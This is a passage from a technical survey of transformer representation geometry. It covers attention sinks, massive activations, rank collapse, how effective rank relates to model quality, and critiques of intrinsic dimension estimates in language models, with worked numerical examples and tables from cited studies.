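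An attention head can put weight on a sink without adding much to its output. The head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's attention weight and adds up the results. If 90% of the weight goes to a sink whose value vector is close to zero, the other tokens contribute a tenth of what they otherwise would. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore see sinks as a way of scaling attention to suit the context. They found that about 95% of the extreme values in hidden states occurred at tokens that also attracted extreme amounts of attention, and that these tokens had comparatively small value vectors.

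Massive activations can create attention sinks through normalization. Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length. In Llama 2 7B, a hidden state with values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and about 0.2 in the rest has a length of about 3,000. Rescaling it to the standard length of 64 leaves about 55 and −32 in those two coordinates and 0.004 in the others. This almost erases the token's distinguishing information, so attention heads receive nearly the same vector for that token in every text and can learn to direct spare attention to it.

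The order of events fits this mechanism. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

However, a model can have either one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one change at a time:

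| Model | Perplexity | Largest value | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46% |
| Extra normalization after each attention and MLP step | 9.8 | 520 | 45% |
| Normalization replaced by a function that limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 153 | 61% |
| A gate that lets each head reduce its own output | 10.1 | 186 | 6% |
| Trained to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens before them | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13% |

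The second and third models lost most of their massive values but kept their sinks. The last model had fewer sinks, but its massive values were ten times as large. The gate nearly eliminated both sinks and massive values, probably because it lets heads reduce their output without a sink.

### Whether models need massive activations

All these models have similar perplexity, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard massive activations as a by-product of the standard design. Others think the activations have a purpose. According to *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, they work with attention sinks to prevent so much mixing between tokens that all the hidden states become alike.

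*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested one version of the by-product view. The residual stream is both the model's working space and the place where its final answer builds up. If massive activations exist because these two roles conflict, separating the roles should make the activations unnecessary. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams, a scratch stream that layers could overwrite and a protected stream that they could only add to. By the end of training, the models computed their predictions from the protected stream alone.

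The outlier reappeared in the protected stream. The table compares the 290-million-parameter versions on two ratios: the average size of the largest coordinate relative to the median coordinate, and the largest coordinate's size at the first token relative to its average over all tokens.

| Where measured | Largest coordinate ÷ median | First token ÷ all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
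| Standard model with extra normalization inside attention | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream with a stronger penalty on adding to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The 160-million-parameter model gave a similar result, with a first-token ratio of 3.04. Vemula concludes that the models depend on the feature and rebuild it wherever they compute their answer.

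A simpler explanation is that the protected stream's outlier may have come from the scratch stream. Each layer adds a transformed copy of the scratch stream to the protected one, the transformation starts out leaving the copy unchanged, and the outliers in the two streams were in the same coordinate. The standard model's largest coordinate was about as large at other tokens as at the first, which makes it more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. The version with extra normalization predicted text about as well without concentration on the first token, which suggests that the concentration was unnecessary.

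Vemula trained each version only once, and the larger models may have been undertrained, since their perplexity was worse than that of the smaller ones (about 56 against 41). Sun, Canziani and colleagues' results on much larger models are stronger evidence, and suggest that language models benefit from some way to reduce attention but don't need huge values to do it.

### How one token can make a cloud look one-dimensional

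Measures based on singular values depend on the squared lengths of hidden states, so one very long hidden state can determine the result for an entire text. For example, if a text has 100 tokens with mutually perpendicular hidden states, and the first has length 1,000 while the other 99 have length 10, the first has a squared length of 1,000,000 and the others add up to 9,900. The first token therefore accounts for 99% of the total.

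| Measure | 99 ordinary tokens | With the long token added |
|---|---|---|
| Largest squared share | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Effective rank (plain singular values) | 99 | 20 |
| Exponential of matrix entropy (squared singular values) | 99 | 1.1 |

Matrix entropy falls almost to its value for a one-dimensional cloud, even though the ordinary tokens are as varied as before. Effective rank falls less because it doesn't square the singular values. The average cosine barely changes, since the long token is in only 2% of the pairs. The long token also has little effect on TwoNN. Its two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so it adds one log ratio near zero to the average and raises the estimated dimension by about 1%.

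Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this result. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total squared length that the hidden states have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, that total is M plus whatever the other tokens contribute, so

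σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is the fraction of R that lies along that direction. Dividing by the total, M + R, shows that the largest squared share is at least (M + αR)/(M + R). When M is 100 times R, this is at least 0.99 even if α is zero. A massive activation therefore forces matrix entropy to be low, whatever the other tokens contain.

### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues found that matrix entropy falls sharply in the middle layers of many models and then rises again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that massive activations, which appear and disappear at about the same depths, cause most of the drop. Across several models, entropy fell in the layers where the length of the first token's hidden state increased sharply (correlation −0.9). Skean and colleagues had instead interpreted this "compression valley" as a stage at which a model discards irrelevant detail.

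They then removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. The size of the effect on entropy is unclear because the paper's text gives entropy in bits, while its plots show it as a fraction of the maximum. For a text of 100 tokens, an entropy of 0.5 would mean about 1.4 directions in use if it is in bits, but about 10 if it is a fraction of the maximum.

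The pattern also occurs in GPT-OSS, a family of open models that OpenAI released in 2025. Its attention heads have a built-in way to discard spare attention, yet the first token still develops massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest this happens because the built-in option, unlike a real token, can't supply a constant value.

If one token causes the valley, low entropy in the middle layers is poor evidence that the model has condensed the meaning of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think compression is useful, partly because classifiers trained on hidden states do best at 25 to 75% of a model's depth, which overlaps with the valley. That range is too broad to show that compression is why the classifiers do better there. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared entropy and representation quality more closely and found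 that the layer with the lowest entropy isn't the one with the best text representations.

### Differences between model families

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found the same kind of collapse in some model families but not others. They counted how many principal components were needed to explain most of the variance in the hidden states of words in ordinary sentences. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, very few components explained 90 or even 95% of the variance. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, the number declined gradually. The largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B.

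The low figure for Llama is surprising, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large values in almost all of its layers. The likely explanation is that Llama and Gemma normally put a special marker before the first word, and the massive activation occurs at that marker. Li and Subramani measured only words, so they would have missed it. Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia usually start with the first word, so the sample includes the massive activation. OLMo 2 also fits this explanation, since Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it. The apparent difference in geometry between these families may therefore come largely from whether they use a start marker.

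Li and Subramani found that classifiers could still identify grammatical features such as tense and number from hidden states in the collapsed, low-dimensional layers. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that removing the variation along a model's highest-variance directions, while keeping the average, did not impair its function. The directions that dominate a spectral measure can therefore have little effect on what the model does.

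### Correcting the measurements

The easiest correction is to leave out the first token, but this doesn't always work. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), leaving it out reduced the share of variance explained by the first principal component from 96.7% to 3.9% in GPT-2, but only from 92.4% to 88.2% in the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 160 million parameters. Something other than the first token must produce the dominant direction in that Pythia model, possibly massive activations at later tokens.

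Rescaling every hidden state to the same length keeps tokens with unusually long hidden states from dominating a measurement, wherever they occur. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) examined a middle layer with 1,024 coordinates in which one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The version of effective rank that uses squared singular values was 1.06 before rescaling and 309 after. The value before rescaling was so close to the minimum of 1 that it couldn't have fallen noticeably if the model had deteriorated. Rescaling doesn't remove outlier dimensions, which affect nearly every token, so last-layer measurements also need centring or standardizing.

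Whether a correction is needed depends on which tokens are in the cloud. Prompt-level clouds include the first token unless the researcher removes it. Dataset-level clouds of last tokens avoid it, although in some models a text that ends in a full stop can still contribute a massive activation. In Llama 3.1, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one coordinate held 32% of the variance across the tokens of a text. At the token where the model was about to respond, the soft count of directions in use, computed as in IsoScore, was 10.2 before standardizing and 14.2 after, so the extreme coordinate had little influence there. A figure for the whole text would not have shown this.

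## Rank collapse and what effective rank says about a model

In rank collapse, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike until they all point in one direction and the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. A single very long hidden state can also make a set of hidden states look one-dimensional, even though the other tokens stay distinct. Complete collapse ruins a model, but a low effective rank is harder to interpret because good models can have one too.

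### Why repeated attention averages tokens together

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so each token receives a weighted average, and averaging can't move the tokens further apart. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each puts 70% of its attention on itself and 30% on the other. After one layer their values are 3 and 7, and after two layers 4.2 and 5.8. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 4 to 1.6. (A real head also multiplies the vectors by weight matrices, which can stretch the gap again.)

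If the attention weights were fixed, the gap would shrink by the same factor at every layer. In a real network it can shrink faster, because the attention weights depend on the hidden states. Tokens with similar hidden states also have similar attention weights, and two tokens with identical weights receive identical averages.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, worked out how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers. They split each hidden state into a part that all tokens share and a remainder, and let r measure the size of the remainders. With one head per layer, their bound for a single layer is

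r(after) ≤ c · r(before)³,

where c grows with the size of the attention weights. Two of the three factors of r come from the attention scores, because the part of a score that matters here depends on the product of two tokens' remainders. The third comes from the remainders that the head then averages. If c is 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. If r starts at 2, the bound grows to 8 and then 512, so it guarantees nothing. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues saw collapse over a much wider range than the theorem covers.

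The theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other token, but models that generate text attend only to earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes a later result for these models, which shows that pure attention still collapses at an exponential rate if all the other tokens can reach one token, directly or through others. The first token of any text meets this condition. Letting tokens attend only to their neighbours slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it.

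### How skip connections and MLPs keep tokens apart

Adding each step's output to the residual stream creates a skip connection, which lets a vector pass through a layer unchanged. Dong and colleagues describe the network's output as a sum over routes. At each layer, a route goes through one of the heads or skips them all. With six layers and two heads per layer, there are 729 routes, of which 12 go through exactly one head and one goes through none. Short routes like these keep the tokens distinct even though the long routes collapse.

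They checked this by isolating routes of different lengths in networks trained on three toy tasks, such as sorting letters. Routes through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long routes did little better than guessing.

Dong and colleagues proved only that some settings of the weights stop the remainders from shrinking. Their simplest example is a network whose attention outputs nothing at all. The proof doesn't show that trained models avoid collapse. After removing the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, they found that all three collapsed rapidly. MLPs should slow the collapse by amplifying small differences between tokens, but they didn't help in this test. The test may understate their effect, because removing the skip connections gave them inputs unlike any they saw in training.

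Attention with a skip connection can even push tokens apart. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) analysed a simplified network that repeats one attention layer with fixed attention weights. Attention leaves the component that all tokens share unchanged and multiplies every other component by a factor a between −1 and 1. The layer's remaining weights multiply the result by a factor w, and the skip connection adds the original, so the whole layer multiplies each component by 1 + wa.

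| | Shared component (a = 1) | A difference between tokens (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| w = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the shared component outgrows the difference, and the tokens become alike. In the second, the layer subtracts part of the average, so the difference fades more slowly than the shared component. The rank can still fall to 1 in the second case, because all but one pattern of differences may fade, leaving the tokens at different points on a single line. "Collapse" can therefore mean that the tokens are identical or the much weaker condition that they lie on one line.

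### Blurring in long sequences

Rank collapse comes from depth. Long texts cause a related problem even in a network of fixed depth, because the softmax can't keep attention sharp over an unlimited number of tokens. If one token's attention score is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight is about 148 times that of each of the others. Among 100 tokens it gets 60% of the attention, but among 10,000 it gets 1.5%, and the head's output is close to a plain average.

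In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) distinguish rank collapse from what they call representational collapse. In rank collapse, every token's vector comes close to the average of all of them. In representational collapse, a text ends in the same token twice, and the vectors of those two tokens become indistinguishable as the text before them gets longer. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but the last two vectors can become indistinguishable while the others stay varied. They also consider strict rank collapse a problem mainly of networks without nonlinear steps.

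They argue that attention sinks protect against both, because attention that goes to the first token doesn't mix the other tokens together. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that this altered the other tokens' vectors much more when they had removed the start marker that serves as the sink. About 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong sinks. But sinks can't be the only protection, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model that had hardly any sinks and predicted text just as well.

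### Two ways to fail before training starts

A skip connection prevents collapse only if it is strong enough. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated the required strength for transformers with random starting weights. Their theory depends on the strength of the skip connection and on β, which sets how widely attention scores vary.

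Rank collapse occurs when β is small. All scores are then nearly equal, so every token attends to everything and receives about the same average. When β is large, each token attends to a few arbitrary tokens. The tokens stay distinct, but training becomes unstable. This second failure is called entropy collapse because the entropy of the attention weights falls.

For very long texts the switch is sudden. If the hidden states have a standard length and an average cosine of ρ, it happens at

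β = √(2 / (1 − ρ)).

For ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 1.49. At any lower β, one attention layer without a skip connection raises the average cosine from 0.1 to 1. At twice the threshold, the cosine rises only to 0.18, but each token effectively attends to two others. Giorlandino and Goldt conclude that training works best with a small β and a skip connection strong enough to offset the averaging, and that the strength needed depends on the number of layers. They trained a 60-layer BERT from two starting points in each of the three regions. As predicted, the runs that started in either collapse region failed.

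### What happens in collapsed networks

Normalization also affects the balance. The original transformer used post-norm, which rescales each hidden state after every addition. Later models mostly use pre-norm, which rescales only the copy that goes into each step. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, point out that the residual stream of a pre-norm model grows with depth, so each new attention update changes it less. In a post-norm model, the update stays the same relative size at every layer.

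Wang and colleagues traced the growing similarity to the averaging in attention. At the start of training, attention roughly averages all earlier tokens, and when they subtracted that average, most of the growth disappeared. The MLP steps counteracted the growth only slightly. They then trained 48-layer post-norm models with 180 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.0006, training was stable for 40,000 steps, but at 0.0008 the model collapsed at around step 2,644. They explained that the model stayed collapsed because post-norm also shrinks the gradients on their way back to the early layers, but they could not explain what set off the collapse at that step.

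If every position has the same hidden state, the model must make the same prediction everywhere, and the best such prediction gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in the language. The collapsed models' loss (average surprisal) stayed close to the loss of that prediction.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, deliberately caused collapse to see whether it can be repaired. They trained small language models with 12 or 24 layers and about 10 million parameters, then gradually weakened the skip connection from full strength to 2%. They measured stable rank, which is the total squared length of the centred hidden states divided by their squared length along the main direction, and equals 1 when all the states lie along one line. The models collapsed at 2 to 3% skip strength, and their loss rose by more than 1.7, to about 7.6, which is again close to the loss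 from predicting with token frequencies alone.

Further training didn't help because the weights that determine where each token attends got almost no gradient from the main task. When all tokens are alike, it makes no difference which ones a head attends to. Adding a penalty for low rank to the loss didn't help either. One version produced a gradient about 9% as large as that of the main task, so the penalty wasn't simply too weak. It failed because its gradient, though strong in the first layers, faded before the later ones, where the collapse was completed.

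The rank recovered in all 18 networks when the skip connection was restored to full strength. When Hofmann and Mäder raised its strength gradually, the rank recovered only at 25% or more, over ten times the strength at which it had collapsed. When they set it directly to 10%, the rank recovered in 7 of the 18 networks. The longer a network had been collapsed, the more slowly its rank recovered, if it recovered at all. But in all 42 networks whose rank recovered after the skip connection was restored, the loss was still 0.21 to 0.56 above that of a healthy network when the experiment ended. Some of this gap may come from training time lost during the collapse, but anyone monitoring only the rank would have judged these networks repaired too early.

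### Whether trained models collapse

Ordinary trained models can't be fully collapsed, or they would predict the same token at every position. The evidence for partial collapse is mixed. Dovonon and colleagues found that, among several pretrained models, the image models trained on ImageNet moved towards collapse with depth. A small image model trained on other data moved away from it, and a BERT trained on the Pile alternated between the two.

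Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, report stronger signs of collapse in a language model. They trained GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text and found that the most common cosine between tokens was 1, both halfway through the network and at the last layer. However, Timkey and van Schijndel had traced most of the average cosine in GPT-2's last layer to a single coordinate, so the tokens may differ much more than their cosines suggest. Masumura and Taki also built a version in which each layer reuses attention scores from earlier layers. It had lower cosines, and perplexity improved from 20.9 to 19.6, though in a Llama-style model it improved only from 14.5 to 14.3. The new version also changes the skip connection, so lower similarity may not be the reason for the better predictions.

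Unusual designs come closer to real collapse. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) describes models of about 370 million parameters that stack seven attention layers in a row. At a high learning rate, their early layers had a stable rank close to 1 and an effective rank below 10. Replacing attention with Mamba-2 layers kept both much higher. The attention model's hidden states also had norms that were orders of magnitude larger. A few hidden states with extremely large norms could account for part of the low rank, just as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed for a massive activation at the first token.

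### When falling rank accompanies better performance

If lower rank meant a worse model, rank should rise as training improves a model. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured rank at many points during the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. It used dataset-level clouds from the last layer and the version of effective rank based on squared singular values.

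The loss fell almost steadily, but the rank did not. It dropped during learning rate warmup, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned which short word sequences are common, and fell again as they got better at answering factual questions that depend on longer context. Kulkarni and colleagues reverse this result when they cite it, associating low rank with memorization and high rank with generalization. In OLMo 2 7B the rank later began to rise again, so the rank doesn't follow a fixed sequence that we could use to judge how far along a model is.

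Li and colleagues also tested how much a model relies on the directions with the most variance. OLMo 2 7B answered 97% of a set of science questions correctly, and its accuracy was still 97% after they removed the top ten directions. Accuracy fell to 16% when they kept only those ten, and to 31% when they kept only the top fifty. Effective rank can therefore be low because a few directions hold most of the variance, even though the model relies on many others that hardly affect the measure.

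Falling effective rank may still do harm that doesn't show up in current performance. According to *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), successive rounds of fine-tuning lowered effective rank while scores on the target task kept rising, but the models became harder to adapt to other tasks. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026), however, argues that making token representations more alike can help when it suits the task.

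### One hundred and eight small models

To study how rank relates to quality, Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models that differed only in chosen ways. Comparing finished models from different developers can't show this relationship, because such models differ in nearly everything. The study used six model sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting the token tables), and trained each size with 18 combinations of batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes before each update), weight decay (which steadily pulls all weights towards zero), learning rate, learning-rate schedule and amount of training text.

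The main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, as a percentage of its maximum. Models with a higher rank tended to have a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). But 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss, about 5, had ranks from 40 to 80%, and among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had ranks from 10 to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest rank.

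The training settings explain much of this pattern:

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mainly in small models | Falls, then rises again |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate | Hardly changes | Falls in small models, rises in large ones |
| Learning rate kept higher at the end | Rises | Rises |
| More training text | Rises | Falls |

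Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches the most frequent tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average this out. The last row of the table is ambiguous because they raised the batch size along with the amount of text to keep the number of updates constant, so the larger batches alone could have raised the rank.

Low rank was a useful warning sign in one situation, when weights were compressed by storing them with fewer digits, as developers often do to save memory. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a very low rank and a good loss but got much worse after this compression. Across all the models, rank had a correlation of about −0.2 with loss after compression, even when the researchers controlled for the training settings. Rank did not reliably predict how well models learned from fine-tuning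 on code or how much they forgot in the process.

### Late degradation

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, which earlier studies attributed to the low rank of the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that its attention and MLP steps run one after the other instead of in parallel. In Pythia, the loss rose late in training just as the rank dropped sharply. Neither happened in the OLMo model. Another OLMo version, trained with smaller batches and on less text, ended up with a much lower rank and still didn't degrade.

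So a low rank isn't enough to cause the problem. The paper also claims that low rank isn't necessary for it, but gives no example of a model that degrades while its rank stays high. The low-rank OLMo model trained on only 8 billion tokens, so it had less time to deteriorate. Its rank fell gradually, while Pythia's fell abruptly, so a sudden drop may still be a better warning sign than a low value.

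### Hidden states and the limits of scale

The results so far concern a weight matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the rank of last-layer hidden states varied much less between models and that batch size hardly affected it, although strong weight decay raised it. The table shows how the weight matrix's rank and the hidden states' rank each correlate with loss.

| What the researchers controlled for | Unembedding matrix | Last-layer hidden states |
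|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and amount of text (straight-line fit) | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Model size and amount of text (standard scaling law) | −0.72 | 0.73 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

Without any controls, models whose hidden states had a higher rank predicted worse, the opposite of the result for the unembedding matrix. Model size probably explains this, since the correlation vanishes in the second row. The scaling-law fit barely changes either correlation, which suggests that it failed to remove the effect of size. With all settings controlled, neither correlation is statistically significant. Adding either rank to a forecast based on size, text and computing power explained less than an additional 1% of the variation in loss.

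Because the study controls for training settings, it can't rule out that rank matters. If large batches improved a model by raising its rank, for example, holding batch size constant would hide that benefit. But for someone who already knows how a model was trained, rank adds almost nothing to the forecast.

The study's more serious limit is scale, because its largest model is tiny by current standards. Among models of the same size, the correlation between the rank of the unembedding matrix and loss, controlling for other settings, was 0.02 for the smallest models and −0.48 for the largest. Only the correlation for the largest models is statistically significant, and each rests on just 18 models. The difference could mean that rank becomes more informative as models grow or, as Kulkarni and colleagues suspect, that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them.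 The study shows that rank can be misleading, but not how often it is in large models. Li and colleagues' results show that it can also be misleading in models with several billion parameters, at least for hidden states.

### Averaging over tokens can create a false collapse

Even a correct formula can give a misleading effective rank when applied to averaged vectors. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained a six-layer network with MLP steps but no attention on artificial sequences of 64 tokens. In one set, each token depended so strongly on the previous one that a sequence tended to stay among a few tokens. For 64 of these sequences, effective rank was between 8 and 11 at every layer when each of the 4,096 tokens had its own row. It fell to about 1 when they first averaged each sequence into one vector.

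Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute the low value to the sequences, which form a few clusters after averaging. Averaging can also lower the rank more simply, by shrinking the independent parts of the hidden states while preserving a vector they share. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an independent random vector of length 10. The shared direction then holds about half of the total squared length. In the average of 64 tokens, the shared vector keeps its length while the random part shrinks to about 1.25, so the shared direction holds more than 98%. The same effect could lower the rank of Skean and colleagues' averaged clouds. Subtracting the overall mean would remove the shared vector's contribution.

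Token-level rank did collapse on a second set of sequences, in which each token had little influence on the next. It fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer, yet the network's loss was within 0.001 of the best it could achieve. Without attention, the network could not use the other tokens, so its best prediction for a hidden token was the same everywhere, and making the hidden states alike did not increase its loss.

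## Whether intrinsic dimension estimates measure dimension

The effective rank of a set of hidden states can be computed exactly, but researchers have to estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between a few thousand points, and the estimate can be wrong. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that estimates for neural networks don't even show which of two layers has the higher dimension. If this is right, the peak in the estimates at the middle layers isn't a peak in dimension, and the abstraction-phase view needs a different basis.

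### Why a layer shouldn't raise the dimension

The argument concerns pointwise dimension, which is what TwoNN, GRIDE and similar methods try to estimate. Take a point x, and let p(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of it. On a surface of dimension d, p(r) is proportional to rᵈ when r is small, so halving the radius divides the probability by 2ᵈ. The pointwise dimension is this exponent in the limit of vanishing distance:

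d(x) = lim ln p(r) / ln r, as r → 0.

The argument also needs the idea of a Lipschitz map. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that, for all x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

Such a function can stretch distances by at most a factor of L. Multiplying by a matrix, applying the usual activation functions, normalizing and adding to the residual stream all meet this condition, and so does any chain of these steps. Standard attention does not meet it over all possible inputs, but it does if the inputs stay within a bounded region.

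Now apply a Lipschitz layer to the data. Everything within r of x ends up within Lr of f(x), so the larger ball around f(x) has at least as much probability as the original ball around x. If q is the new probability function, then q(Lr) ≥ p(r). Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(Lr), which is negative for small r, gives

ln q(Lr) / ln(Lr) ≤ ln p(r) / (ln L + ln r).

As r shrinks, ln r goes to minus infinity and the constant ln L becomes negligible. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer and the right side the dimension before it. A layer can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening the cloud, but can't raise it.

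Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and applied GRIDE to the last-token hidden states at six scales, from k = 2 to k = 64. In all three models the estimated intrinsic dimension rose, mainly in the early layers. Researchers often treat such estimates as lower bounds and compare layers on the assumption that the error is similar in each. If the true dimension never rises from one layer to the next, that assumption is false, because the error must differ between layers.

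### Last tokens and finite texts

This contradiction is less clear for language models than for image networks. The theorem relates a layer's whole input to its whole output, but the clouds contain only the last token's hidden state from each text, and attention makes that state depend on all the earlier tokens. Suppose every text has two tokens, and each token's hidden state varies along a single direction of its own. The last-token cloud starts with dimension 1, but has dimension 2 if attention adds the first token's hidden state to the last token's. The theorem still holds, because the two tokens together have two dimensions both before and after the layer. The true dimension of a last-token cloud can therefore rise, most obviously in the early layers, where the last token starts with no information about the rest of the text.

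Schulte and Rügamer have another argument, specific to language models, that this objection doesn't affect. A vocabulary is finite, so the possible texts form a list that one could in principle number, and each text gives one hidden state per layer and position. However small a ball around a hidden state becomes, its probability never falls below the probability of the text at its centre. In the definition above, ln p(r) then stays finite while ln r goes to minus infinity, and the dimension is exactly 0. (They exempt images, because pixels are a digital approximation of something continuous, whereas no smooth path leads from one word to another.)

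Schulte and Rügamer are right in the strict sense, because the hidden states have dimension 0, and an estimate of 40 neither approximates 0 nor bounds it from below. But the strict dimension is 0 in every layer, for ordinary and shuffled text, before and after training, so it can't be used to compare these cases. The useful quantity is the number of directions in which hidden states vary at the distances that separate one text from another.

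At those distances, a Lipschitz layer can raise the estimate without violating the theorem. If 1,000 points are scattered in a strip of length 1 and width 0.00001, nearest neighbours are typically about 50 times farther apart than the strip is wide, so TwoNN returns roughly 1. A layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 100,000 turns the strip into a square, and TwoNN returns roughly 2. Both shapes are two-dimensional. The estimate rises because the layer amplifies differences in the second coordinate that were too small to affect the distances between neighbours.

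### What remains of the abstraction phase

If the estimate describes a cloud of hidden states at a finite scale, the mid-layer peak means that neighbouring texts differ in more ways there than in other layers. The abstraction-phase view requires only this. A model that works out a sentence's tense or topic can make that information affect the distances between hidden states, even though the information was already in the text.

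Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood scale separately for each layer, so part of their peak could come from changes in scale. Those changes are unlikely to be the main cause, because Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates at fixed scales, as did Osman and colleagues. The comparisons with shuffled text and untrained models also remain valid, since they don't require the estimate to equal the true dimension.

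An intrinsic dimension estimate can't be taken as a literal count, so an estimate of 40 gives no reason to think that a layer encodes 40 features. It also can't show that the extra directions concern grammar or meaning, because the evidence for that comes from probes.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that future estimators should, at a minimum, give estimates that do not rise from one layer to the next. This is reasonable for an image network when the cloud contains each layer's complete output. But for last-token clouds, an estimator that correctly detected a rise caused by attention would fail this requirement.

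### What moves the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances between neighbours to find out what changes the estimates. These distances grew with depth, and in the early layers the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. For example, if the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the log ratio is 0.095 and the estimate is 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances lowers the log ratio to 0.049 and raises the estimate to 20.5. In the later layers the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster than the nearer ones, and the estimates fell.

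They link the growing distances to the growing length of the hidden states, but length alone can't explain the estimates, because multiplying every hidden state by the same number leaves all the ratios unchanged. The texts must also move apart in different directions. The width of the hidden states and their average cosine don't account for the pattern either, since the width is 4,096 in every layer and the cosine stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

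Schulte and Rügamer found that the dimension estimates most closely matched matrix entropy, computed after centring the hidden states. Both measures rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. The researchers suggest interpreting the estimates as a sign of how evenly the variance is spread across linear directions.

That goes too far, because two measures can follow similar curves through the layers and still respond differently to a change in the text. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in their sentences, the intrinsic dimension collapsed while the number of straight directions needed to explain 99% of the variance rose. Their use of that count instead of entropy may account for some of the difference. Still, if intrinsic dimension mostly reflected the spread over straight directions, we wouldn't expect one to fall as the other rose.

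### Underestimates in high dimensions

Artificial point clouds with a known dimension let us measure the error directly. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at random from solid balls and compared TwoNN with the older maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), which uses more neighbours. Both estimates fell below the true dimension, and the gap grew sharply as that dimension increased. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in spaces with more and more coordinates hardly changed the estimates, so the width of the hidden states doesn't cause the underestimation.

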